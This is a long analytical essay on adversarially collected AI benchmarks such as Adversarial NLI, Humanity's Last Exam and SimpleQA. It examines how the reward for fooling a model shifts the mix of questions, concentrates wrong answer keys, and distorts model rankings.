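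It is also uncertain how much of the intended reasoning the models learned from the later rounds. After training on all the data, RoBERTa got 48.9% of the round 2 test set and 44.4% of the round 3 set right, compared with about 33% for guessing. A version that saw only the statements, without the passages, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the test sets, but habits of phrasing could also account for most of the improvement over guessing.

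### How far can repetition go in theory?

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, study the process mathematically. They assume that a perfect model exists, and that builders can always find a model that errs on at most a small share *ε* of its training mix. After each round, annotators return a representative collection of the latest model's errors. The builders combine these with the earlier data in equal parts and train again. At the end, the models vote on each answer.

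If the original data already match the target distribution, three rounds reduce the error from *ε* to the order of *ε*².

1. The first model errs on at most *ε* of all questions.
2. Its errors make up half of the second training mix. The second model can therefore err on at most 2*ε* of them, so both models are wrong on at most 2*ε*² of all questions. By the same reasoning, the second model errs on at most 2*ε* of the original questions.
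3. The third mix has three equal parts, which are the original data and the errors of each earlier model. The third model can err on at most 3*ε* of each part. It therefore shares at most 3*ε*² with the first model's errors and 6*ε*² with the second's.
4. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 11*ε*² of questions.

With *ε* at 1%, the vote errs on at most 0.11% of questions.

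More rounds don't guarantee a better result. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error stays at or above *ε*²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the builders weight the data and the votes. This shows that progress can stall, but not that it always will. It stalls in these cases because of a kind of forgetting. With equal weights, each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mix as new ones arrive. By the hundredth model, each set makes up 1%, so a model allowed to err on 1% of the mix could get all of that set wrong again.

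To see whether stalling happens outside such constructed cases, the researchers simulated the process on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images. They used only examples that a model had already classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to the examples that each new model missed. The error still didn't reach zero. Runs that started well tended to stay ahead, and continuing the poor ones didn't improve them enough to catch up.

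In a more elaborate design, the researchers run the three-round process three times, feed the errors of each combined model into the next run, and let the three combined models vote. This lowers the error to the order of *ε*³ but requires nine rounds of data collection.

Wrong or disputed labels make things worse. Suppose a share *δ* of examples, larger than *ε*, has random labels. No model can learn those labels, so these examples keep turning up among the errors that each round selects. Shirali and colleagues prove that they come to fill a substantial part of the training mix, for a number of rounds that grows with *δ*/*ε*. Human checks can remove clear mistakes but help less with questions on which careful people disagree.

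The theory doesn't account for the shift in what people write. It assumes that annotators return errors in the same proportions as in the target distribution, but paid writers may favor errors that are quick to produce. If nobody writes questions that cause a certain type of error, the next training mix won't contain it, and the three-round guarantee no longer holds.

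## Do recent benchmarks written against large language models show the same shift?

Several recent benchmarks contain the kinds of questions one would expect from people rewarded for fooling a model, including batches of near-identical questions and questions with wrong answer keys. But none of these benchmarks includes a comparison set written by similar people without a model to fool, so it is unclear how much of this comes from the reward.

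### How the questions got in

The best known of these benchmarks is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions collected from experts around the world. The version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and other people with graduate degrees. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models failed, while a multiple-choice question went forward if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

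Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question also became a co-author of the paper. As in *Beat the AI*, contributors earned nothing for a question that the models answered correctly.

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions that test whether a model can recall facts without searching. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the question writers as "AI trainers", people who produce and label data for the company. Each trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one was wrong. For most of the project, all four came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier.

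This rule is lenient. If each of the four models answers a type of question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, 59% of those questions pass. If each model is right only 40% of the time, 97% pass. Questions that the models miss three times as often are therefore only about 1.65 times as likely to pass. But models from one company tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the rule more selective than this calculation suggests.

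Trainers also wrote the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, which tests whether a system can find obscure information on the web. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the benchmark's makers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve the questions, a check that can cause a selection effect by itself.

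The older benchmark *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. It filtered questions by trying them on the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and discarding those the model answered correctly. This left 437 questions, to which it added 380 unfiltered ones.

### Mathematics and hummingbirds

Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, biology and medicine 11%, and computer science 10%. Physics, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed category make up 9% each, chemistry 7%, and engineering 4%.

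The organizers say that they deliberately emphasized mathematics, as a test of deep reasoning. They also required short, unambiguous answers, which a mathematician can supply more easily than a historian of ideas or a literary critic. And the experts each wrote about their own field, so the shares depend heavily on who took part. For these reasons, the shares don't establish that the experts found the models weak at mathematics.

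Selection may have raised the share of mathematics questions. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which stumped the models. If mathematics made up less than 41% of the attempts, then the models must have answered, or the reviewers rejected, a larger share of the questions in other subjects. Phan and colleagues don't break the attempts down by subject.

Many questions ask about obscure details. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The instructions are again enough to explain this, because they listed precise historical details, trivia and local customs as suitable topics and barred anything that a simple web search would answer.

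In one guideline, the organizers encouraged writers to change a question if a model answered it correctly but with faulty reasoning, for instance by changing the number of answer choices. Adding choices makes a lucky guess less likely but does not change the question's subject, so a count of questions by subject would not show the revision.

### 119 questions about Colombian towns

In SimpleQA, 32.8% of the answers are dates, 24.1% are people, 15.3% are numbers and 9.9% are places. The large share of dates looks like the reverse of the shift in the reading-comprehension studies, where people who faced a model asked for dates less often. This could be because those earlier models could easily find a date in the passage they were given, whereas SimpleQA's models had to supply it from memory.

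The instructions may explain the dates just as well. Every question had to have a single answer that would never change, and Wei and colleagues told trainers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". One of their sample questions asks for the day, month and year on which a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. A trainer with the source open can ask for all three with no extra effort, which gives the model three chances to make a mistake.

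The repetition in the dataset is better evidence that the trainers looked for shortcuts. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 questions, 2.7% of the dataset and about 8% of its date questions, are about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. Another eight are about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven are about which episode of *South Park* something happens in. Allowing only one question per source document removed 28.5% of the questions.

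Haas and colleagues suspect "misaligned incentives". This fits the argument about pay per minute, because once a trainer has written one municipality question, the next takes only a new name and date. If the models missed the first question, they will probably miss the next too.

But people paid per question might write a batch of similar questions even without a model to fool. Malaviya and colleagues found that workers who faced no model also reused wording from one question to the next. Wei and colleagues don't say how they paid the trainers. OpenAI released no writer IDs, so Haas and colleagues could only guess that similar questions came from the same person. The rejected questions would show whether trainers settled on municipalities after the models had answered their questions on other topics.

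Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified, a smaller benchmark of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, with fewer near-copies and a more even mix of topics and answer types. When they had to choose among similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. The benchmark therefore went through adversarial selection twice, first while people wrote the questions and again when Haas and colleagues chose which to keep.

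### Wrong answer keys

As in *Beat the AI*, rejecting the questions that models get right concentrates those with wrong answer keys.

The totals for Humanity's Last Exam show how strong this effect can be. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong answer key, and all of these stumped the models. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review, or 16%. Even fairly careful writers could produce a set with such a high share of wrong keys, unless the reviewers caught them. The reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, but the organizers didn't expect them to verify each solution in full.

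FutureHouse, a research organization that builds AI tools for science, examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It combined human review with AI analysis and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading based on the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

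Phan and colleagues replied with their own estimates. They had students from leading American universities solve 200 of the questions in full, and discussed each objection with the question's writer and the auditors until they agreed. This gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, with a margin of error of about five points for a sample of that size. For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review by several experts gave about 18%. Counting a question as flawed if even one expert objected raised that rate to 25%, close to the FutureHouse figure.

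They mainly argue that one reviewer is not enough. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that confirmed the answer. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which no literature search can confirm, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These points are a reasonable defense of individual questions, but even 18% is a high share for a test on which small differences between models matter. And when only a question's author can confirm the answer, it is hard for anyone else to tell whether the answer is wrong.

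The organizers also paid people to report errors. Scale AI, which ran the project with the Center for AI Safety, announced this "bug bounty" together with a cleaned beta version. The organizers removed questions that models could answer by searching, and announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did a larger review, *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, accepted 1,143 after revision, and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers. Some needed only a better explanation of the solution or corrected notation, and many of the uncertain ones came from fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the team found answers hard to verify.

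Still, when the answer key was at fault, its answer was usually incorrect rather than vague or incomplete. One question concerned a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often the checking model would accept a draft if the two models were identical. The key gave a rate below 1, because drafting and checking use different computing routines, which can produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so models that understood the method were marked wrong.

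The table shows accuracy for four of the models that Zhai and colleagues ran on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the items whose question or answer the team changed.

| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Changed items, original | Changed items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
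| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Apart from random variation, only changed items can raise the score, so dividing the gain on all items by the gain on the changed ones gives the share that changed. For the first three models this is 26%, higher than the 15.4% that Phan and colleagues estimated, partly because Zhai and colleagues also changed notation in questions whose answers were right.

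After correction, all seven models in the published results did better on the changed items than on the benchmark as a whole. One would expect this if fairly easy questions had entered the benchmark because a faulty question or key caused the original models to fail them. But it isn't proof, because the whole benchmark includes the uncertain items, which may also have wrong keys, and these later models might answer questions that GPT-4o would have missed even with a correct key.

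The corrections may also favor the models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models appear in the comparison, and they used models' answers to find suspicious questions. Experts made the final decisions, but a wrong answer key is easier to find this way when the models disagree with it than when they make the same mistake.

SimpleQA provides another way to examine the same effect. Wei and colleagues had a second trainer answer every question independently and kept only those on which the two trainers' answers agreed. After checking 1,000 random questions, they estimated that about 3% were flawed. Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They had chosen those 1,218 partly because they were hard for models, which would raise the share of flawed questions. They also judged questions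 by a different standard, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

### What stands in for a control group

TruthfulQA comes closest to having a comparison set, because it kept filtered and unfiltered questions apart. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered questions. But the same people wrote both sets, and they used the filtered questions as inspiration for the unfiltered ones. They had already seen what fooled GPT-3, so any shift in their writing is probably present in both sets. The difference between the sets mostly reflects the filtering, and can't show what they would have asked if they had never consulted a model.

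For *ABench* (2026), experts wrote 2,895 open-ended questions that test models against a Chinese system of values. Each question gives the model a role, such as diplomat or doctor, and hides malice or a logical trap in the scenario. The instructions asked for questions subtle enough to avoid an automatic refusal but clear enough to understand. The stated quality rules cover the question and its reference answer but don't require that a model fail first. So although the method is described as adversarial in the title, it is closer to standard question collection with demanding instructions. The traps come from those instructions, which is a reason not to treat trick questions in other benchmarks as proof that writers learned from a model.

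*BenchBench* (2026) offers a better comparison, but it tests automated benchmark generators rather than human writers. Each generator produces a set of standard questions and a set meant to stump strong models. The strong models were less accurate on the second set, by amounts that varied widely with the generator and the subject. Some questions in such sets are hard only because they are badly posed, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how good a generator is at finding real weaknesses. A similar study that used human experts and counted question types as well as errors would come close to providing the comparison that Humanity's Last Exam lacks.

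In the benchmarks written by people, a skewed mix of questions could therefore have at least three causes besides the reward for fooling a model. The instructions asked for certain kinds of questions, the organizers recruited certain kinds of people, and any prizes depended on what the judges liked. The randomized study rules out most of these explanations because its standard group had the same passages and nearly the same instructions, but these benchmarks have no similar comparison group.

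### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts have less freedom than crowdworkers to change their subject. A crowdworker who finds that questions about dates don't fool the model can ask about something else in the same passage. An organic chemist will keep writing about organic chemistry, but can add another step to a reaction or choose a rarer compound. Among experts, a shift would therefore occur mainly within subjects, so the published shares of mathematics or chemistry questions are a poor measure of it.

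The question writers also had different incentives. Workers in the randomized study wrote many questions for small bonuses, while an expert with one accepted question in Humanity's Last Exam became a co-author on a paper in *Nature*. Experts had fewer questions to write and more at stake in each, so they had less reason to save time with a template. The 119 municipality questions are typical of people who write in bulk.

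The prizes went to the questions that the organizers judged best, so a question that relied on a simple trick was unlikely to win $5,000. It could still earn its writer co-authorship if it passed review. Reviewers sent comments to the writers in a first round, whereas crowdworkers in *Beat the AI* got no such feedback. Reviewers then approved the final questions in a second round. This process reduced 13,000 submissions to about 6,000 candidates and then to the public set and a private one.

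Expertise doesn't by itself keep bad questions out of a benchmark, and experts' mistakes are harder to catch. If a crowdworker highlights the wrong words in a passage, another worker can notice within a minute, but an expert's mistake may take another specialist hours to find. The organizers estimate that about 15% of the published questions remain in dispute.

### Did the questions stay hard?

Language models got much better at Humanity's Last Exam within about a year. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1. Both models were used to screen the questions, so their scores are low by design, and they are above zero partly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. GPT-5, which came out later, scored 25.3%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions,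 or 48.2% after the corrections by Zhai and colleagues. Today's leading models are several generations newer and probably score higher.

SimpleQA stayed difficult somewhat longer. Its main score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. GPT-4o scored 38.4 in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 in September 2025. The questions were also hard for models that the trainers had not written them against. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, although it declined to answer more than a third. But the difficulty lies in remembering rare facts. When Haas and colleagues let models use search tools on SimpleQA Verified, the models came close to a perfect score.

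TruthfulQA has lost most of its difficulty, and Haas and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that no longer separate leading models. Its filtered half is also hard to extend, because the version of GPT-3 used for the filtering is no longer available. *Benchmark Inflation* therefore limited its new set of comparable questions to the unfiltered kind.

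## What does the shift do to benchmark scores and rankings?

A different mix of questions can change which of two models scores higher, even if the models stay the same. Keeping only the questions that one model missed also puts that model and closely related ones at a disadvantage. Models that differ widely in ability usually keep their order despite both effects, but models of similar ability can swap places.

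### How the mix alone can reverse a ranking

Let *w(t)* be the share of a benchmark's questions that belong to type *t*, and *a(t)* a model's accuracy on that type. The model's score is

score = Σ *w(t)* *a(t)*

Suppose model A answers 85% of date questions and 50% of numerical questions correctly, while model B answers 90% and 40%. The table applies these figures to the three mixes of questions from the earlier invented example: those people first wrote, those left after selection, and those left after selection when the writers had also adapted.

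| Date / numerical | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| 50% / 50% | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| 27% / 73% | 59.5 | 53.6 |

Selection alone is enough to put A ahead. A leads by 10 points on numerical questions and trails by 5 on dates, so the two models tie when a third of the questions are numerical, and A leads when more are. If A were better at both types, no mix could put B ahead.

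Each ranking is correct for its own mix of questions. B is the better choice for people who mostly ask about dates, and A for people who mostly ask about numbers. A ranking misleads when the benchmark's mix differs from the mix of questions users will ask.

Researchers have measured smaller shifts than the one in this example. In the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues, "what" questions made up 36.8% of the standard set and 51.9% of the questions that fooled BERT. If A's lead over B were 10 points larger on "what" questions than on the rest, this shift would add 1.5 points to A's overall lead. In the image study, number questions rose from 12.3% to 41.9%, which would add 3 points if A's lead were 10 points larger on those questions. Shifts of this size can reverse the order of models with close scores. They could reverse models 10 points apart only if the gap between the models varied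 far more from one question type to another.

Simulations in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000-question tests from a large pool at random, stratified by subject, or in the proportions of one of two existing evaluations. The mix of questions affected language models' scores and individual ranks and reversed some comparisons between pairs of models, even when the overall order of the leaderboard held.

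Rankings reverse only when models have different strengths, and on tests of capability they often don't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the 48 that gave usable results. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched each other. Models good at one were mostly good at the other, so changing the mix of reasoning and knowledge questions would seldom reorder them. But the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and across that range, differences in general ability can hide the smaller differences in strengths that determine the order of closely matched models.

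The mix of questions matters more on safety tests. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. On a test that combined both kinds of request, the proportion of harmful ones could largely decide which model came first.

Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks gave more similar rankings when they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. Format predicted this similarity better than the concept the benchmarks were supposed to measure. They didn't study adversarial collection, but their result suggests that rankings could change if question writers move towards a format that fools the model more often, even when the topics stay the same.

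### Why the adversary does worst on its own test

The calculation above assumes that a model is as accurate on the kept questions of each type as on the discarded ones. That can't be true for the adversary. If B is the adversary and misses 10% of date questions, the benchmark keeps only the ones it missed, so B scores zero on date questions.

A answers 85% of all date questions correctly, but its score on the kept questions depends on how many of B's errors it shares. If A missed every question that B missed, it also scores zero on the kept questions, and if it missed none of them, it scores 100%.

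The adversary's score of zero is partly bad luck. Bartolo and colleagues retrained each adversary and tested the copies on the validation questions written to fool it. The copies of BERT got 19.7% exactly right, those of RoBERTa 15.7% and those of BiDAF 10.7%. A new model that scores 15% on such a set may therefore be no better than the adversary, so a retrained copy's score is a fairer baseline than zero.

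The retraining test also gives a rough idea of how much of BERT's failure was luck. If its errors had been pure luck, a retrained copy should have scored about 53% on the kept questions, which is the share of all attempts the original won. If the errors had all come from weaknesses that persist through retraining, the copy should have scored close to zero. Its actual score was nearer to zero, although the comparison is loose because a model could win an attempt with a partly correct answer.

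Retraining removes the errors a model made by chance, but not the weaknesses shared by models of the same design. Bartolo and colleagues trained fresh copies of BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD together with all three adversarial sets, then tested them on held-out questions. The table gives exact-match scores. The last column shows RoBERTa's lead when both models were trained on SQuAD alone.

| Test questions | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead | Lead after SQuAD alone |
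|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.5 | 74.2 | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Written against BiDAF | 57.7 | 59.8 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Written against BERT | 52.1 | 55.1 | +3.0 | +6.9 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 43.0 | 41.6 | −1.4 | −1.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa each did relatively better on the questions written to fool the other model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that each class of model may have its own weaknesses. RoBERTa leads on the set written against BiDAF, the most neutral of the three adversarial sets, but a benchmark built against RoBERTa would put BERT first.

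Each adversarial test set has only 1,000 questions. If the two models disagree on about a fifth of them, the standard error of each lead is about 1.4 points, so BERT's narrow win on the last set could easily be due to chance. But after training on SQuAD alone, RoBERTa's lead differs by 8.1 points between the set written against BERT and the one written against RoBERTa, which is about four times the standard error of that difference.

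### Filtering with 18 different models

Comparing two adversaries can't show how stable a ranking is in general. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They could use that many because they filtered existing questions instead of paying people to write new ones. Their main results therefore concern only the selection effect.

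The study used four non-adversarial benchmarks. MNLI and SNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The study then filtered these benchmarks for each adversary.

1. They partly trained the adversary on the task and used it to turn every example into a list of numbers.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers on these numbers, each on a different random part of the training data.
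3. They removed every test example that at least three quarters of the classifiers got right.
4. They repeated the last two steps until few examples were left to remove.

They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining examples. They kept an example only if many classifiers got it wrong, so one unlucky training run matters less here than in *Beat the AI*.

Filtering with stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for all models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but no model scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would give about 33%.

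The models' ranking depended on which adversary was used, even when Phang and colleagues excluded cases where a model was tested on data filtered with that same model. On MNLI and SNLI, the strongest adversaries greatly distorted the ranking. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied.

Phang and colleagues suggest two explanations for this instability. Filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models, or the remaining questions may be so hard that models are mostly guessing, which makes ranks noisy. The second explanation could account for much of the disorder on MNLI and SNLI, where the strongest filters narrowed the scores to a range of about ten points. Spread across that range, 18 models would be only about 0.6 points apart on average, while each score would have a margin of error of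 about three points even with 1,000 questions left.

When the filter was built from the same base model (the pretrained network) as the model being ranked, almost every model fell in the ranking, most by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise alone can't explain this, because it should have moved some models up, and none rose.

The filters also favored questions that people disagree on. In MNLI and SNLI, five people had labeled each test example, and the original researchers kept an example if at least three agreed.

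| MNLI examples | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Full test | 88.5% |
| Left by the weakest adversary | 87.2% |
| Left by BERT (large) | 79.8% |
| Left by the strongest adversary | 73.2% |

On average, 4.4 of the five people agreed on the label for an example in the full test, but only 3.7 agreed on one that survived the strongest filter. The surviving examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled, and Phang and colleagues couldn't tell which. Whatever the reason, the filtered test compares models on the examples whose correct answers are least certain. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such examples and asking models to predict how people's answers are split, since a single "correct" label hides the disagreement.

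### How much of this applies to questions people wrote?

Phang and colleagues have much less evidence on tests that people wrote against a live model. They trained models on ordinary data and tested them on the sets from *Beat the AI* and *Adversarial NLI*. Only two of the 18 models, BERT and RoBERTa, had been used as adversaries in building these sets, and both were weaker than the adversaries that had distorted the filtered rankings most.

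The results look similar to the filtering results but milder. Questions written against stronger adversaries were harder for all models, though stronger models still did relatively well. In the first round of *Adversarial NLI*, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored well above it. In the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models, the strongest in the study, scored higher.

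RoBERTa scored well below chance on those last two rounds, in which people wrote questions to fool RoBERTa models. A model that does worse than guessing must be systematically wrong, as one would expect if people chose the questions because a closely related model got them wrong.

Phang and colleagues didn't draw strong conclusions from so few datasets. They also didn't examine question types, so their results don't show how much of the penalty for the adversary comes from what people wrote and how much comes from which questions the researchers kept.

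### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl argue that filling a benchmark with questions that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it useful.

1. If one model clearly beats another on a benchmark, it should also beat it on any other sound test of the same task.
2. The benchmark must therefore cover all the skills that the task needs.
3. Questions that fool one model may not cover them, because the skills that the model has mastered drop out.
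4. A new model can score well on such questions by making different mistakes from the adversary, without making fewer.
5. Ordinary questions can also separate strong models, provided that the labels are reliable and there are enough questions.

When a test has fewer questions on skills a model has already mastered, a later model's decline in one of those skills is easier to miss. In the randomized study, dates made up 15.3% of the standard set in the ELECTRA comparison but only 5.9% of the questions that fooled ELECTRA. If a new model's accuracy on dates fell by 20 points, its score would drop by 3.1 points on the standard set but only 1.2 points on the questions that fooled ELECTRA.

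A less accurate model can score higher on the benchmark if it shares fewer of the adversary's mistakes. Suppose the adversary misses 200 of 1,000 questions, and these become the benchmark. Model C misses 150 of the 1,000, 120 of them in the benchmark. Model D misses 200, but only 40 of them are in the benchmark.

| | All 1,000 questions | The 200 kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 80% | 0% |
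| Model C | 85% | 40% |
| Model D | 80% | 80% |

D easily ranks first on the benchmark, although on the full set it is no more accurate than the adversary and C is more accurate than both. Bowman and Dahl point out that developers could even aim for this result, for instance by avoiding the adversary's training data. They describe this as a possible incentive and give no example of anyone acting on it.

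The size of the problem depends on how much models' errors overlap. If all the other models share about the same proportion of the adversary's errors, the adversary is at a disadvantage but the others keep their order. Models related to the adversary probably share more of its errors, as the results for BERT and RoBERTa suggest. A benchmark built against one company's model may therefore lower the score of that company's next model more than a competitor's.

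### Replies to the objection

Defenders of adversarial collection can accept much of this and still defend such sets as stress tests. Kiela and colleagues, who proposed Dynabench, care about a model's worst case, and a test of worst cases doesn't need easy questions. This is a good reason to collect the questions, but a weaker reason to rank models by them. The questions that are hardest for the model people were trying to fool may not be the hardest for another model, in which case the other model gets an easier test.

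Bowman and Dahl themselves see a role for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool each of several systems and the organizers compare how difficult that was. No model then has to answer questions chosen because another model got them wrong. *Beat the AI* came close to this with three models. People fooled BiDAF most often and RoBERTa least often, which ranks the models in the expected order without giving any of them a score of zero by design.

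Another reply is that filtered tests often keep models in nearly the same order. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 questions to 7,262. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The top three stayed the same, and 21 models moved by at most one place. The gap between the five best and the five worst models also grew, from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

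This result is less reassuring for questions chosen because one model failed on them. *MMGist* aimed to remove questions that models could answer without relying much on the image and questions that had become too easy to separate models, so its selection was less likely to penalize a particular model. Even with a rank correlation of 0.98 across models of very different strength, models of similar strength can change places, and two of the 27 models moved by more than two places.

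Hard questions also let a test be smaller when models are very accurate. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but Bowman and Dahl say that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions. The usual formula, in which the number needed is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² for an accuracy *p* and a difference *d*, gives a factor of about 12. Even a test 12 times as large is expensive, so the claim that ordinary questions are good enough depends on someone paying for it.

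Ordinary tests are skewed too, as Bowman and Dahl acknowledge. People ask a search engine only what they think it can answer. Experts tend to write about problems their field already studies, and crowdworkers writing without a model produce many easy and repetitive questions. So an adversarial benchmark may be no further from the target distribution than the ordinary one it replaces. But selecting questions because a model fails them is a particular problem for rankings because, unlike the other skews, it targets one of the models being ranked.

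### Recent tests for filtering bias

Builders of some recent benchmarks have checked whether the models they used to select questions distorted the results. Language models wrote the questions in these projects, so the checks aren't direct evidence about paid writers.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, tested whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese. They kept a request only if at least two of five models refused it. Other models from the same families as those five might look safer than they are, because the test contains requests that their families already refuse. This is the opposite of the bias expected in *Beat the AI*.

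Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from other families, on a safety scale from 1 to 10. The three models from other families averaged 6.17. Claude models averaged 8.81, GPT models 8.75 and Qwen models 6.27, while Gemini and DeepSeek models scored lower than the comparison group, at 5.66 and 5.62. The researchers conclude that the gaps reflect real differences in safety, since a general advantage should have raised the scores of all five families.

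Three outsiders are too few to rule out a sizable bias. A test that treated each model as one data point found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but the researchers' 95% interval for the filtering families' average advantage runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points. Filtering could also have helped some families more than others. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model used in both filtering and evaluation, scored 9.06, below the larger Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. This is weak evidence against an advantage, because the larger model may be safer anyway.

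Liu and colleagues also checked whether models did better on conversations written by their own family. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower, after adjusting for each model's and each question's average. This could mean that Claude was good at finding its own family's weaknesses, or that it wrote milder conversations. Claude models were already near the top of the scale, so milder conversations would have raised other models' scores more and shrunk Claude's lead.

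*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) examines legal multiple-choice questions that models can answer from the options alone, without reading the question. Filtering against one model didn't stop a better model from doing this. The surviving questions may also reflect the particular tendencies of the filtering model. The more often another model chose the same options as the filtering model when neither saw the question, the more the filtering lowered the other model's score. This pattern rests on 12 data points and depends heavily on one of them.

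Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, dealt with the problem by leaving the models used to find questions out of the ranking. Their program searched for questions that five smaller models answered differently depending on a person's sex, race or religion. They then used about 400 of these questions to compare nine other models. These models didn't show significantly more bias on questions found with a model from their own family.

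They also varied how much bias a question had to elicit before they included it. The models' scores rose and fell with this threshold, but only a few neighboring models swapped places in the ranking. The ranking therefore doesn't depend much on how strict the selection was. It might still be different without any selection, which this comparison couldn't test because every version of the test drew on questions from the same search.

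The search drifted much as the incentive argument predicts paid writers will. Smaller models kept responding as if Christians don't eat pork, and questions about food soon crowded out others in the religion set, until Staab and colleagues told the program not to generate them.

A change in wording seems to have affected the ranking more than the threshold did. When the researchers replaced explicit statements such as "I am a female co-founder" with names that suggest a person's sex, race or religion, measured bias fell by about 40% on average. Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B showed the most bias with the explicit statements but less than Gemini 2.5 Pro with the names.

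## How can a benchmark be hard without this shift?

Benchmark builders can limit the shift by controlling which types of question people write, and can correct part of it by keeping the questions the model answered correctly. No single change to adversarial collection removes the writing shift, the selection effect and the dependence on one adversary all at once. Researchers have rarely measured how any remedy changes the mix of question types.

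### Editing given questions

Kaushik and colleagues proposed having workers edit existing questions until the model fails. A worker given a date question starts from it, whether or not date questions pay well. This counters the writing shift but not the selection effect, because edited date questions may still fool the model less often than edited numerical ones.

They didn't test the idea. They cite two projects that had done something similar, but in neither did people edit questions.

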